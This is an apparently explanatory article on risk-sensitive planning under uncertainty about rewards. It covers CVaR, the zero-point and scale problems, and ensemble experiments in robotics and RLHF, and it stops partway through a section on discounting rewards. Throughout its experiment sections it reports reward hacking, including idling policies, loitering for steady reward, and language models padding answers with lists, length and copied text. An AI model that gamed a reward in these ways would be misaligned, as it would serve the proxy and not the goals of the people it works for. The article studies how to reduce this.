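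All these algorithms were designed to handle chance when the reward is known. To use them with feedback about the reward, a designer could add the posterior over rewards to the state, so that each piece of feedback acts like a random transition. This makes the state much larger, and CVaR then covers both chance and uncertainty about the reward.

If no feedback will arrive, BROIL's linear program can find the whole policy at once. If the robot still replans halfway through, it should account for what it has already done. Suppose it plans to hedge by making fifty staples and then fifty paperclips. If it replans after the staples and considers only the remaining fifty items, it will split them equally and finish with 75 staples and 25 paperclips.

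### Can forecasts of the measure be scored?

Another property, elicitability, allows forecasts of a risk measure to be judged against data. A measure is elicitable if a penalty calculated from the forecast and the outcome has its lowest average when the forecast is correct. Squared error is such a penalty for the mean. For VaR at the worst 5%, the penalty is proportional to the size of the error and 19 times as heavy when the return lands below the forecast as when it lands above. The entropic measure is also elicitable, because a forecast of it can be converted into a forecast of the average of exp(−θX) and scored by squared error.

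CVaR is not elicitable on its own, and the eight-hypothesis example shows why. The correct forecast is 1 for each half of the list. Any penalty that has its lowest average at 1 for both halves also has its lowest average at 1 for the whole list. But the CVaR of the whole list is −1.75, so no penalty has its lowest average at the correct forecast in all three cases. Suitable penalties do exist for forecasting VaR and CVaR together. The worst case isn't elicitable either, because adding a very unlikely disaster changes the correct forecast completely but hardly affects the average penalty.

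The larger obstacle under reward uncertainty is a lack of outcomes to score forecasts against. A robot with one owner faces one true reward function, which people may never observe. A developer can score forecasts after deploying a system on many tasks and obtaining careful human judgements of the results. The developer can then check a VaR forecast by counting how often the true return fell below it. With 1,000 judged tasks, checking a CVaR forecast for the worst 5% relies on only about 50 of them. This is a good reason to report VaR alongside CVaR, but it doesn't make VaR a better rule for choosing policies.

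## Comparing reward hypotheses: the zero point and the scale

Every risk measure compares a policy's return under one reward hypothesis with its return under another. The evidence behind a reward posterior seldom supports such comparisons, because it shows which policies a person prefers, and many different sets of numbers express the same preferences.

Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely and a robot must choose between policies A and B. In each pair below, the first number is the return under the first hypothesis.

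| | Returns from A | Returns from B | Worst case picks | Mean picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 10, 2 | 4, 5 | B (4 against 2) | A (6 against 4.5) |
| Second hypothesis plus 20 | 10, 22 | 4, 25 | A (10 against 4) | A (16 against 14.5) |
| Second hypothesis times 10 | 10, 20 | 4, 50 | A (10 against 4) | B (27 against 15) |

In every row, A is better under the first hypothesis and B is better under the second. A person for whom the second hypothesis is true would make the same choices whichever row described their preferences. But either adjustment changes whether the worst-case rule selects A or B, and the rescaling also changes which has the higher mean.

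CVaR at any tail level up to 50% matches the worst case here. The entropic measure with θ = 1, which already depends on the overall units of reward, also switches from B to A when the 20 is added.

Adding a constant to every return doesn't change which policy is best. This is the argument for translation invariance, and it also applies when the constant differs between reward hypotheses. Of the main risk measures, only the mean meets this stronger requirement, because the constants change every policy's average by the same amount.

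### What the evidence leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what unlimited data of various kinds would reveal about a reward function. Potential shaping is a change to the reward that most data can't reveal. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a long run, each state's number is added at one step and subtracted at the next, so everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), the term for the starting state. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which Φ is the same everywhere.

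| Evidence, in unlimited amounts | Fixes the zero point? | Fixes the scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations from a perfect demonstrator | No | No |
| Demonstrations from a demonstrator with a known pattern of errors | No | Yes |
| Error-free choices between complete runs | No | No |
| Choices between lotteries over complete runs | No | No |
| Choices between complete runs, with a known pattern of errors | No | Yes |
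| Choices between fragments of any length, with a known pattern of errors | Yes | Yes |

The "known pattern of errors" is the Boltzmann model, in which people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. If someone picks the better of two runs 73% of the time, the model implies that the returns differ by 1/β, where β describes how reliable the person is. Doubling the assumed β halves the inferred difference, so the scale comes from an assumption about errors. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of error wouldn't reveal the scale. The last row fixes the zero point only because it includes comparisons between a single step and no step at all, which few people are asked to make.

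The later paper *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the same ambiguity for the three most common models of a demonstrator.

Even perfect knowledge of one person's attitude to gambles doesn't help us compare reward hypotheses. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, a philosophy paper by Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, illustrates the problem with two people. Alice's utility function shows how strongly she prefers coffee to tea, relative to her other preferences, and Bob's does the same for beer and vodka. But these functions give no meaning to the claim that Alice's preference is twice as strong as Bob's. The same problem arises with two reward hypotheses, which describe two people the robot's owner might turn out to be.

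The zero point matters in a different way when some policies finish sooner than others. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) considers people who compare clips of behaviour by their total reward. If both clips last ten steps, adding 1 to every reward adds 10 to each total, so the preference between them doesn't change. But in a task that ends on success, the same change can make never finishing the best policy for a robot, and the constant can't be inferred from these comparisons.

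Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) met a similar problem in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, where they learned rewards for Atari games from ranked demonstrations. In Beam Rider, longer games also tended to have higher scores. A policy that did nothing until the emulator timed out, after 99,994 steps, had a posterior mean return of 102.5, while the best of four trained policies had 57.6. Doing nothing scored zero in the game, and its VaR at the worst 5% was −1,557. The large gap between its mean and its VaR amounts to less than 0.02 per step.

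### Subtracting a baseline

The second version of Brown and colleagues' BROIL method scores each policy on its margin over the demonstrator, v(π, r) − v(π_E, r). Any constant added to both returns cancels, so the choice of zero point does not affect the score.

In the example with A and B, suppose B is the baseline. A's margins are then 6 and −3, and B's are both 0, so the worst-case rule picks B. Adding 20 to the second hypothesis doesn't change these margins. If A is the baseline, B's margins are −6 and 3, and the rule picks A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this effect in the appendix to *Inverse Reward Design*. If one of two actions has a value of zero under every hypothesis, a worst-case planner will choose it unless every hypothesis favours the other action. They object that the zero in a feature encoding is usually arbitrary. It doesn't affect their reward posterior, because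 a constant added to the features in the training environment cancels out of the inference, but it does affect the robot's planning.

They compared three reference points:

- **The starting state.** Its value is zero under every hypothesis, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.
- **The average feature counts from training.** An uncertain robot tries to reproduce the behaviour that the designer's proxy led to in training.
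- **The total reward available.** For each hypothesis, the planner subtracts the logarithm of the sum of exp(return) over all possible paths. When returns are large, this is close to the return of the best path.

The training counts worked best in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, and they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

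Subtracting a baseline treats the baseline as equally acceptable under every hypothesis. That makes sense for a robot that will replace the demonstrator, because any harm the demonstrator does would have happened anyway. It makes less sense if the robot could decline the task. In the grid of red and white cells, subtracting the baseline reduced the influence of hypotheses under which white cells were costly. If nobody needed to cross the grid, that cost would be a good reason to stay off it.

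Measuring each policy's shortfall from the best policy under each hypothesis avoids having to choose a baseline. A falls short by 0 and 3, and B by 6 and 0, so a planner that minimises the largest shortfall picks A. But suppose a third policy, C, returns 0 under the first hypothesis and 12 under the second. The largest shortfalls become 10 for A, 7 for B and 10 for C, so adding C makes the planner switch from A to B, even though it doesn't pick C.

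None of these subtractions determines the scale. With B as the baseline, A's margins are 6 and −3, which average 1.5. If the second hypothesis is multiplied by 10, the margins become 6 and −30, and the average falls to −12.

### The hidden constant in preference-trained reward models

The standard way to train a reward model for a language model has the same gap. It estimates the probability that a person prefers one answer to another from the difference between the answers' scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, and between two models trained on the same data.

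With a single reward model the constant is harmless, because it cancels when the system compares answers to the same prompt. It also cancels if the system averages an ensemble's scores. But if each member has its own constant, Eisenstein and colleagues write, "order statistics like median and minimum are meaningless". The example with A and B shows why, if we treat the two hypotheses as two reward models and the 20 as the second model's constant. A penalty for disagreement also depends on the constants. The variance of the two scores is 16 for A and 0.25 for B before the 20 is added, and 36 for A and 110.25 for B afterward.

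Eisenstein and colleagues add a small training penalty equal to the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair. (Their printed formula adds the penalty to a quantity that training maximises, so the sign should be negative.) Suppose a model gives the preferred answer 7 and the rejected one 5. Subtracting 6 from both scores reduces the penalty to zero and keeps the difference at 2. This moves the zero point to the midpoint between the two scores.

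This assumes that a typical pair of training answers has the same average worth according to every model. For a prompt unlike those in the training data, the constant depends on how each network generalises. The penalty also doesn't equalise the scale. If one member's scores spread twice as far from zero as the others', then for bad answers the minimum will usually come from that member, and for good answers from another. Models trained on toxicity or factual-accuracy ratings of single answers don't need the penalty because the ratings already set a zero.

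### Giving every hypothesis the same size

Researchers usually handle an unknown scale by rescaling each hypothesis's vector of reward weights to length 1. Brown, Coleman and colleagues did this for their Atari rewards to deal with "some of the ill-posedness" of inferring rewards from behaviour, and Javed and colleagues did it for their robot arm.

But several definitions of size are equally natural, and they can lead to different choices. Suppose policy A collects 6 more pieces of litter than policy B but makes 16 more scratches on the floor. Under one hypothesis, only litter matters. Under another equally likely hypothesis, making a scratch is as bad as collecting a piece of litter is good.

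| How the weights are scaled | A's advantage if only litter matters | A's advantage if scratches matter too | Mean picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values add up to 1 | 6 | −5 | A |
| Length 1 | 6 | −7.1 | B |
| Length 1, with scratches counted in tens | 6 | −1.0 | A |

The last row changes only the unit for recording scratches. One scratch has a tenth of the weight of ten scratches, so the vector is longer before rescaling, and rescaling shrinks every weight in it.

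Giving all the weight vectors equal length also ties the weights to each other. The robot arm's reward had two features, the target and a region of unknown value. If the region's weight is −0.95, the target's weight can't exceed 0.31. The hypotheses that treat the region as most harmful therefore also place little value on reaching the target. A planner that focuses on the worst hypotheses will put less effort into reaching the target, although no demonstration suggested that the target's value depends on the region's.

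Rescaling reward hypotheses doesn't set their zero point. The Atari policy that did nothing had a misleading mean return even though every weight vector had length 1.

### The same problem for moral theories

Philosophers face this difficulty when they ask how to act without knowing which moral theory is right. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, represent each theory as a reward function and give it a probability. They note that the probability-weighted average of these functions depends on the units used, so a theory expressed in millionths of a unit would get too much weight.

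Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord recommend rescaling the theories so that the values each assigns have the same variance across the options. They argue that this is the most plausible way to give the theories "equal say". For sequential decisions, Ecoffet and Lehman average the variance over the states the agent encounters.

They test the method on trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards one person. With ten people on the track, a utilitarian theory assigns −1 to diverting and −10 to doing nothing. A theory that counts only the harm an agent causes assigns −1 to diverting and 0 to doing nothing. If these are the only two options in a single decision, equalising the variance gives each theory an equal vote, so the agent diverts the trolley if utilitarianism is more than 50% probable.

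Adding a "doomsday" action, worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under the other theory, increases the variance of the utilitarian values much more, even though both theories rank the action last. Rescaling therefore shrinks the utilitarian case for diverting the trolley, and the agent now needs to be about 77% sure of utilitarianism before it does so. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same effect in trained agents. Deleting the doomsday action would solve the problem here, but they don't see how to extend that solution to harder cases.

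The blog post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that irrelevant options will sometimes affect the choices made by any rescaling method that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one theory determine every choice. A follow-up post defines alternatives to equal variance, such as giving every theory the same maximum and minimum. These also depend on the available options, because an extremely bad option lowers the minimum.

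Rescaling separately for each decision carries a further risk. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that methods that avoid comparing theories, including equal variance, can recommend a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than the opposite series. Suppose a robot has three equally likely reward hypotheses and three optional actions. Each action gains 1 under two hypotheses and loses 10 under the third, a different one each time. If each hypothesis gets an equal vote, the robot takes all three actions and loses 8 whichever hypothesis is true. Scaling whole policies once, instead of individual choices, prevents this particular mistake.

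### The probability of matching a baseline

One kind of statement needs neither a common zero nor a common scale. Let π₀ be a baseline policy, and suppose someone multiplies all returns under a hypothesis r by a positive number a and adds b. Then

a · v(π, r) + b ≥ a · v(π₀, r) + b exactly when v(π, r) ≥ v(π₀, r)

Even if a and b differ between hypotheses, policy π does at least as well as the baseline under the same hypotheses as before, so their total probability doesn't change. In the opening example, A does at least as well as B with 50% probability in all three rows.

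A designer could therefore require a 95% probability that the robot's policy is at least as good as the baseline. This is a VaR constraint, because it holds exactly when the VaR of the margin at the worst 5% is zero or more. Changing the scale can change the size of that VaR but not its sign. It can change the signs of the mean and CVaR, as when A's average margin went from 1.5 to −12. The worst-case margin also keeps its sign, but requiring it to be at least zero means requiring a 100% probability that the policy is at least as good as the baseline.

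With five equally weighted reward models, a 95% requirement means that the new policy must score at least as high as the reference policy under every model. Each comparison uses only one model's scale, so the models' scores don't need to be aligned.

The requirement works as a constraint but not as an objective, since the baseline matches itself with 100% probability and no policy can score higher. The designer needs another rule to choose among the policies that pass, and a rule such as picking the highest mean brings back the problem of scale. The baseline itself also has to be acceptable.

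The main objection, as with VaR in general, is that the constraint ignores the size of losses. The earlier shortcut, which gains 1 with 96% probability and loses 1,000 otherwise, passes the test against a baseline of doing nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman found a similar flaw in another of their methods, which gives each theory a fixed budget of votes. In a single trolley problem, the more probable theory won however many people were on the track. A series of actions that is bad overall can also pass if the robot applies the constraint to each action separately. With twenty equally likely hypotheses, twenty actions could each gain 1 under nineteen of them and lose 100 under a different one. Each action passes at 95%, but together they lose 81 under every hypothesis.

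A defender can reply that if the scale is really unknown, we can't conclude that a loss of 1,000 under one hypothesis outweighs a gain of 1 under another, but the scale is rarely that uncertain. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest asking people for values on a common scale, or inferring one from the choices people make when they are unsure which theory is right. For example, a robot's owner could say how much tidying would justify a 5% risk that the robot throws away something they treasure.

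A loss that every hypothesis values equally can also serve as a common unit. For the robot at the edge of the uncertain ground, all five hypotheses assign the detour a loss of 10, so a loss of 500 is as bad as fifty detours. The sizes of losses are then meaningful, and a constraint that ignores them discards useful information.

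## Does caution reduce reward hacking? The experiments

A fair test of caution keeps the reward posterior fixed, changes only the risk measure, and scores the resulting policies with a true reward hidden from the system. It should therefore compare a cautious rule with the mean of the same hypotheses, not just with a single reward model. A cautious ensemble may outperform a single model because combining several models cancels some of their errors, which a plain average also does.

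### Training a policy on its worst hypotheses

Javed and colleagues designed PG-BROIL, the policy-gradient version of BROIL, for robots that move continuously and have to learn how their surroundings respond. In policy-gradient methods, a system runs its policy, sees which actions turned out better than usual, and makes those actions more likely. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy several times.
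2. Score those runs under every sampled reward hypothesis rᵢ, which gives an estimated return v(π, rᵢ) for each.
3. Find the threshold σ in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR by trying each of these returns in turn.
4. Change the policy in proportion to a weight w for each action taken.

The weight is

w = Σᵢ P(rᵢ) · Aᵢ · [ λ + ((1 − λ)/ε) · 1(v(π, rᵢ) ≤ σ) ]

Here Aᵢ is the action's advantage, how much better it does than the policy's average choice under hypothesis rᵢ. The final term is 1 if the policy's return under that hypothesis is at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.8 and a tail level of 5%, the bracket is 4.8 for hypotheses in the tail and 0.8 for the rest, so an improvement under a hypothesis in the tail counts six times as much. The robot makes no more runs than it would with an ordinary policy-gradient method, but scoring each run many times takes extra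 computation.

For the entropic measure, Javed and colleagues replace the bracket with λ + (1 − λ) · exp(−θvᵢ)/E[exp(−θv)], where vᵢ = v(π, rᵢ). A hypothesis's weight then rises gradually as the policy does worse under it, instead of jumping when the hypothesis enters the tail.

The first experiments used PG-BROIL with a stated prior over rewards. In the experiment with the uncertain ground, training became unstable when λ was near zero. The policy with λ = 0.2 was at least as good as the one with λ = 0 on both the mean and CVaR, and better on one of them, which suggests that training with λ = 0 failed to find the best policy.

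Javed and colleagues suspect that the jump in the weights causes the instability. Their results cast some doubt on this, because the entropic version has no jump but was similarly stable on a pole-balancing task. The two measures also led to similar behaviour elsewhere, except that the most cautious entropic policies cut across the edge of the uncertain ground, whereas the CVaR policies went round it. This doesn't show that CVaR is safer, since a larger θ might have removed the difference.

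### Litter, an unfamiliar region and a boxing game

The more relevant tests infer a posterior from human or simulated preferences. They include TrashBot, a litter-collecting task, and Reacher, a robot-arm task. In Reacher, the demonstrations never entered one region, which sometimes lay between the arm and its target during later training and testing.

Javed and colleagues compared PG-BROIL with five other methods. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrated actions, and GAIL trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations. RAIL adds CVaR to GAIL, but applies it to variation between runs under one reward function. The fourth method maximises reward under the most likely reward function, and the fifth does so under the posterior mean reward function.

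| Method | Litter collected | Steps in grey border | Steps in unfamiliar region | Steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Posterior mean | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The second and third columns are for TrashBot, with episodes of 100 steps, and the last two are for Reacher, with episodes of 200.

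In TrashBot, the posterior mean gave roughly equal weight to picking up litter and being in the white area, so the robot could earn a steady reward by staying in the white area, which is a simple form of reward hacking. But many of the sampled hypotheses gave the white area a negative weight. PG-BROIL had to do well under those too, so staying there was not enough.

But the litter is also in the white area, so the best policy for the posterior mean would still collect as much litter as possible. The robot trained on the mean apparently settled for the easier reward before it learned to earn both. The gap between 1.6 and 8.4 pieces may therefore reflect how easily each objective can be learned as much as which policy is best under it.

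There are other reasons to treat the TrashBot figures carefully. Javed and colleagues report the result for the best λ they tried, which was 0.8 for CVaR and 0.7 for the entropic measure. They kept only 20 samples from the posterior, so the worst 5% was a single reward function. In a separate comparison with the same amount of training, PG-BROIL collected 9.2 pieces of litter but spent 2.0 steps in the grey border rather than 0.1. It seems to have a reliable advantage in collecting litter but not in avoiding the border.

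Reacher is a cleaner test of caution. Both the mean and the most likely reward happened to give the unfamiliar region a positive weight, although nothing in the evidence supported one. PG-BROIL, with λ = 0.15 and a tail level of 10%, mostly kept out of the region and still spent slightly more time at the target. However, the results come from only three training runs per method and vary widely. For example, the posterior mean's figure of 13.5 steps has a standard deviation of 35.0.

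PG-BROIL also did well in the Atari game Boxing, where the system learned from three preferences between mediocre games. The posterior mean rewarded landing punches and gave little weight to the risk of being hit. PG-BROIL took into account both the hypotheses that favored landing punches and those that favored avoiding them. It averaged a score of 23.9, while no other method averaged more than 1.7. This result again comes from three training runs and the best λ, 0.3.

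RAIL, whose caution covers only chance, collected less litter than any other method, which supports treating chance and uncertainty about the reward separately.

### Cautious ensembles in language-model training

In 2023, two groups tested cautious reward-model ensembles in RLHF and drew different conclusions. Coste, Anwar and colleagues used a design introduced by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in their paper, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. A 7-billion-parameter reward model serves as the true reward. It labels pairs of answers, and the experimenters train much smaller reward models on those labels. Overoptimisation occurs when the small models' score keeps rising while the large model's score falls.

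Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each. The models in an ensemble had the same training data but different random seeds. In some experiments, the researchers deliberately made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They scored each answer by the ensemble's mean, its minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

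The experiments used two methods to optimise against these scores. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from a fixed language model and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself.

With best-of-n sampling, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, even at n = 12,500. The mean also showed none with clean labels, but when 25% of the labels were wrong, its true score eventually fell. All three rules beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Much of the benefit therefore came from using an ensemble, and caution helped mainly when the labels were noisy.

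Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, stopped it without notably lowering true reward. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered its final performance. With noisy labels, the best coefficient Coste and colleagues found was 0.1 for the mean and 0.01 for the cautious rules.

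With noisy labels, the five members' disagreement about the answers produced during training, measured as variance, grew about 2.5-fold when the system maximised the mean, but by only about 20% when its objective included a variance penalty. This is good evidence for the mechanism that pessimism relies on, in which optimisation shifts towards answers that the members disagree about and the penalty limits this shift.

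The results held without careful tuning of the settings. Ensembles of four and five reward models performed similarly, both did better than ensembles of three, and a range of variance penalties worked. The cautious rules still helped when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, about as many as the language model they were used to train.

### Hacks that survived the ensembles

Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The models had 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion parameters. Two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, used human preference data. A third, writing summaries consistent with their source, used labelled examples of whether one text supports another.

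The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two of the largest models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they agreed 57% of the time if they shared their pretraining and only 40% if they didn't. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore built two kinds of five-member ensemble, one whose members shared their pretraining and one whose members were pretrained separately.

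The next table gives results for best-of-n sampling with the separately pretrained ensembles. Each figure shows how often a larger reward model preferred the selected answer to one from the starting policy. The system chose among 64 summaries or 32 assistant answers.

| Rule | Summaries, 220 million | Summaries, 770 million | Summaries, 3 billion | Assistant answers, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
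| Single reward model | 68.5% | 79.2% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean | 72.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Median | 71.5% | 84.6% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 84.7% | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Minimum | 72.7% | 84.1% | 88.3% | 79.2% |

With five equally weighted members, the median is VaR at the worst 50% and the minimum is CVaR at the worst 20%, so this table compares versions of several main risk measures. The mean came first in three of the four columns. The cautious rules were slightly ahead only with the smallest reward models, whose errors probably vary more. For the largest summary models, diversity among the members mattered more than the choice of rule. Under the mean, an ensemble with shared pretraining won 87.3% of the time, 2.7 points less than the separately pretrained one, whereas switching from the mean to the minimum lowered the win rate by 1.7 points.

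Reinforcement learning was a harder test of the rules. This table shows the larger model's average score for assistant answers after training against the smallest reward models. Halving the KL coefficient lets the policy move further from its starting point.

| Reward used in training | KL coefficient 0.05 | KL coefficient 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Shared pretraining, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 |
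| Shared pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Separate pretraining, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Separate pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Every score fell when the penalty was weaker, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. At the weaker penalty, caution helped the ensemble with shared pretraining and hurt the more diverse one. The smallest reward models for summaries showed the same pattern at the weakest penalty tested. These experiments don't establish why, but a diverse ensemble's mean may already remove many individual errors, so that also penalizing disagreement mostly discourages good answers.

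Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for hacks by comparing the trained policies' outputs with the preference data. The share of assistant answers containing a list rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data contained one. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, which made them less informative but harder to fault.

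Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so disagreement between members did not reveal the error, and taking the minimum of their rewards would not have removed it.

### Why the two ensemble studies disagree

Both groups found that ensembles beat single reward models, but they disagree about whether caution adds much and whether the remaining reward hacking is serious. Several features of the experiments help explain this disagreement.

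The most important difference between the experiments is the source of the labels. Coste and colleagues took theirs from a model and defined the true reward as that model's judgement. If the model scores long answers too highly, learning to write long answers counts as success. The noise they added to the labels consists of random mistakes, which different reward models may fit in different ways. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their tasks. That data slightly favoured longer summaries, but the preference became strong during training, and all the reward models extended the pattern in the same wrong direction.

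The strength of the search also differed. Choosing the best of 12,500 answers moves a policy up to about 8.4 units of KL divergence from its starting point, compared with about 3.2 for the best of 64. Choosing from fewer answers is less likely to turn up one that a single ensemble member badly overrates, so a cautious rule has less to correct. The size of the reward models matters too. Coste and colleagues relied mainly on models with 44 million parameters, and Eisenstein and colleagues also found caution most useful with their smallest models.

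In reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues tracked the reward and the KL divergence over a fixed number of training steps. Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each KL coefficient. They argued that a partly trained policy may have a lower reward than is possible at the same KL divergence. A longer run also gives hacks more time to develop.

Differences in ensemble diversity don't explain the disagreement. Coste and colleagues reported the better results even though they built their ensembles from a shared pretrained model, which makes the members less diverse and which Eisenstein and colleagues found less effective. The findings are compatible if cautious rules work well against errors that vary between members, which are common with small models and noisy labels, but not against errors that all the members share.

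Both studies are three years old and used ensembles of reward models with at most 3 billion parameters. Larger models might make fewer errors, but the models in an ensemble could still share the errors that remain, so we can't tell from scale alone which result applies.

### CVaR when some behaviour is rarely compared

A more recent experiment isolates the cautious objective better. *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that preference datasets compare some behaviours far more often than others. A trajectory that won two of three comparisons has the same success rate as one that won 200 of 300, but the second result is much more reliable.

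The method uses a beta distribution to represent the probability that a trajectory beats an average one. Its two parameters act like counts of wins and losses. With two wins and one loss, the distribution's standard deviation is 0.24, and with 200 wins and 100 losses it is 0.03. One neural network learns these parameters, and a second learns a distribution of rewards for each step. The method then trains a policy to maximise CVaR at the worst 10%.

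Xu and colleagues tested simulated robots that could take a direct route through a risky region or a safer one around it. They also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table shows the average number of steps two robots, an ant and a swimmer, spent in the risky region.

| Reward model | Objective | Ant | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimate | Mean | 58.4 | 332.9 |
| Ensemble | CVaR | 51.2 | 220.1 |
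| Distribution without the informative prior | CVaR | 44.4 | 252.4 |
| Distribution with the prior | Mean | 53.2 | 230.8 |
| Distribution with the prior | CVaR | 21.8 | 113.6 |

The last two rows differ only in the objective. Compared with the mean, CVaR cut the time in the risky region by 59% for the ant and 51% for the swimmer. It also raised the average return over the worst tenth of episodes, by 16% and 14% of that return's magnitude under the mean. The average return over all episodes was 7% lower for the ant and 13% lower for the swimmer. One would expect both less exposure to bad cases and a lower average if CVaR works as intended.

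The other rows show that CVaR needs a good reward distribution. When CVaR used an ordinary ensemble, or a distribution that didn't account for how often people had compared each trajectory, the ant spent more than twice as long in the risky region as with the full method.

However, the experiment mixes uncertainty about the reward with chance in the robot's movements. Xu and colleagues made the region risky by adding random noise to the robot's movements there, both while collecting the data and during the final tests. The noise made trajectories through the region more varied, so each one appeared in fewer comparisons. But a policy averse only to chance would also have had a reason to avoid the region. Chance probably isn't the whole explanation, since the ensemble with a CVaR objective faced the same noise and benefited much less, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement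 came from each source.

Xu and colleagues also applied their method to two language models, the larger with 8 billion parameters, using preference data about helpfulness and harm. They had GPT-4o assess answers to 280 prompts in 14 categories of harm, and report fewer harmful answers than with standard RLHF. They think this is because harmful answers are rare in the data, so the learned distribution marks them as uncertain. The result is encouraging for larger models, but their method differs from standard RLHF in both the reward model and the objective, so the reduction can't be credited to CVaR alone.

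### Moving less where the reward is uncertain

Uncertainty can also affect how far a policy moves instead of how highly it scores each answer. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, train a language model on the estimated reward R(y) for an answer y, but multiply the usual charge for moving away from the reference policy by the variance of that estimate, σ²(y). The objective is to maximise

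Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) σ²(y) log( π(y)/π₀(y) )

where π₀ is the reference policy. Their printed solution makes the new probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/(βσ²(y))). This can't be right when the variances differ, because adding a constant to every reward would change the answer, although it leaves the original problem unchanged. Setting the derivative to zero under the condition that the probabilities sum to 1 gives

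π(y)/π₀(y) = exp( (R(y) − μ)/(βσ²(y)) − 1 )

with μ a number, the same for every answer to a prompt, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Take β = 1. An answer whose reward is 2 above μ gets 2.7 times its reference probability if the variance is 1, but only 0.61 times if the variance is 4. For an answer 2 below μ, the factors are 0.05 and 0.22. As the variance grows, the factor approaches 0.37 whatever the estimated reward.

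Pessimism lowers the score of every uncertain answer, whereas the variance-weighted penalty makes the policy less likely both to produce an uncertain answer that looks good and to drop one that looks bad. This is reasonable if the reference policy is trustworthy, but less so if it already produces the harmful answer.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of the problem, accounting for the variance never makes a policy more likely to do worse than the reference. They illustrate this with three options, the lowest-valued of which has the least reliable estimate. Ignoring the variances gives a 39% probability of doing worse than choosing at random, while using them reduces it to well under 1%. The proof assumes the errors are independent across answers, average zero, and have known variances. The shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found violate the first two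 assumptions.

The language-model experiments compared 80 policies trained with the method and 80 trained with ordinary reinforcement learning for each pairing of language model and reward model. Few studies repeat training so often, and the repetition allows a direct measurement of how much results vary between runs. The smallest language model, GPT-2, learned from an ensemble of ten reward models, and a separate reward model supplied the true reward. The other language models, including the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, learned from larger models that gave each text an interval of scores.

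The variance-aware policies had consistently less variable true rewards. Lower variability is useful to a developer who can do only one training run, but it isn't the same as less reward hacking, since a method that never changed the policy would also produce very little variation. In the interval experiments, the true reward is also the midpoint of the interval, and the observed reward is a random draw from it. The error is zero on average by construction, which rules out the systematic overestimates that reward hacking usually exploits.

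### Discounting rewards in a grid of traps

The largest reported reduction comes from *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, a paper from April 2026. Its agents move around small grids containing a goal worth 10 and traps. Entering a trap earns an observed reward of 4, but the true reward penalises it. The method divides an action's estimated value by a number that grows with uncertainty:

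adjusted value = estimated value / (1 + kU)

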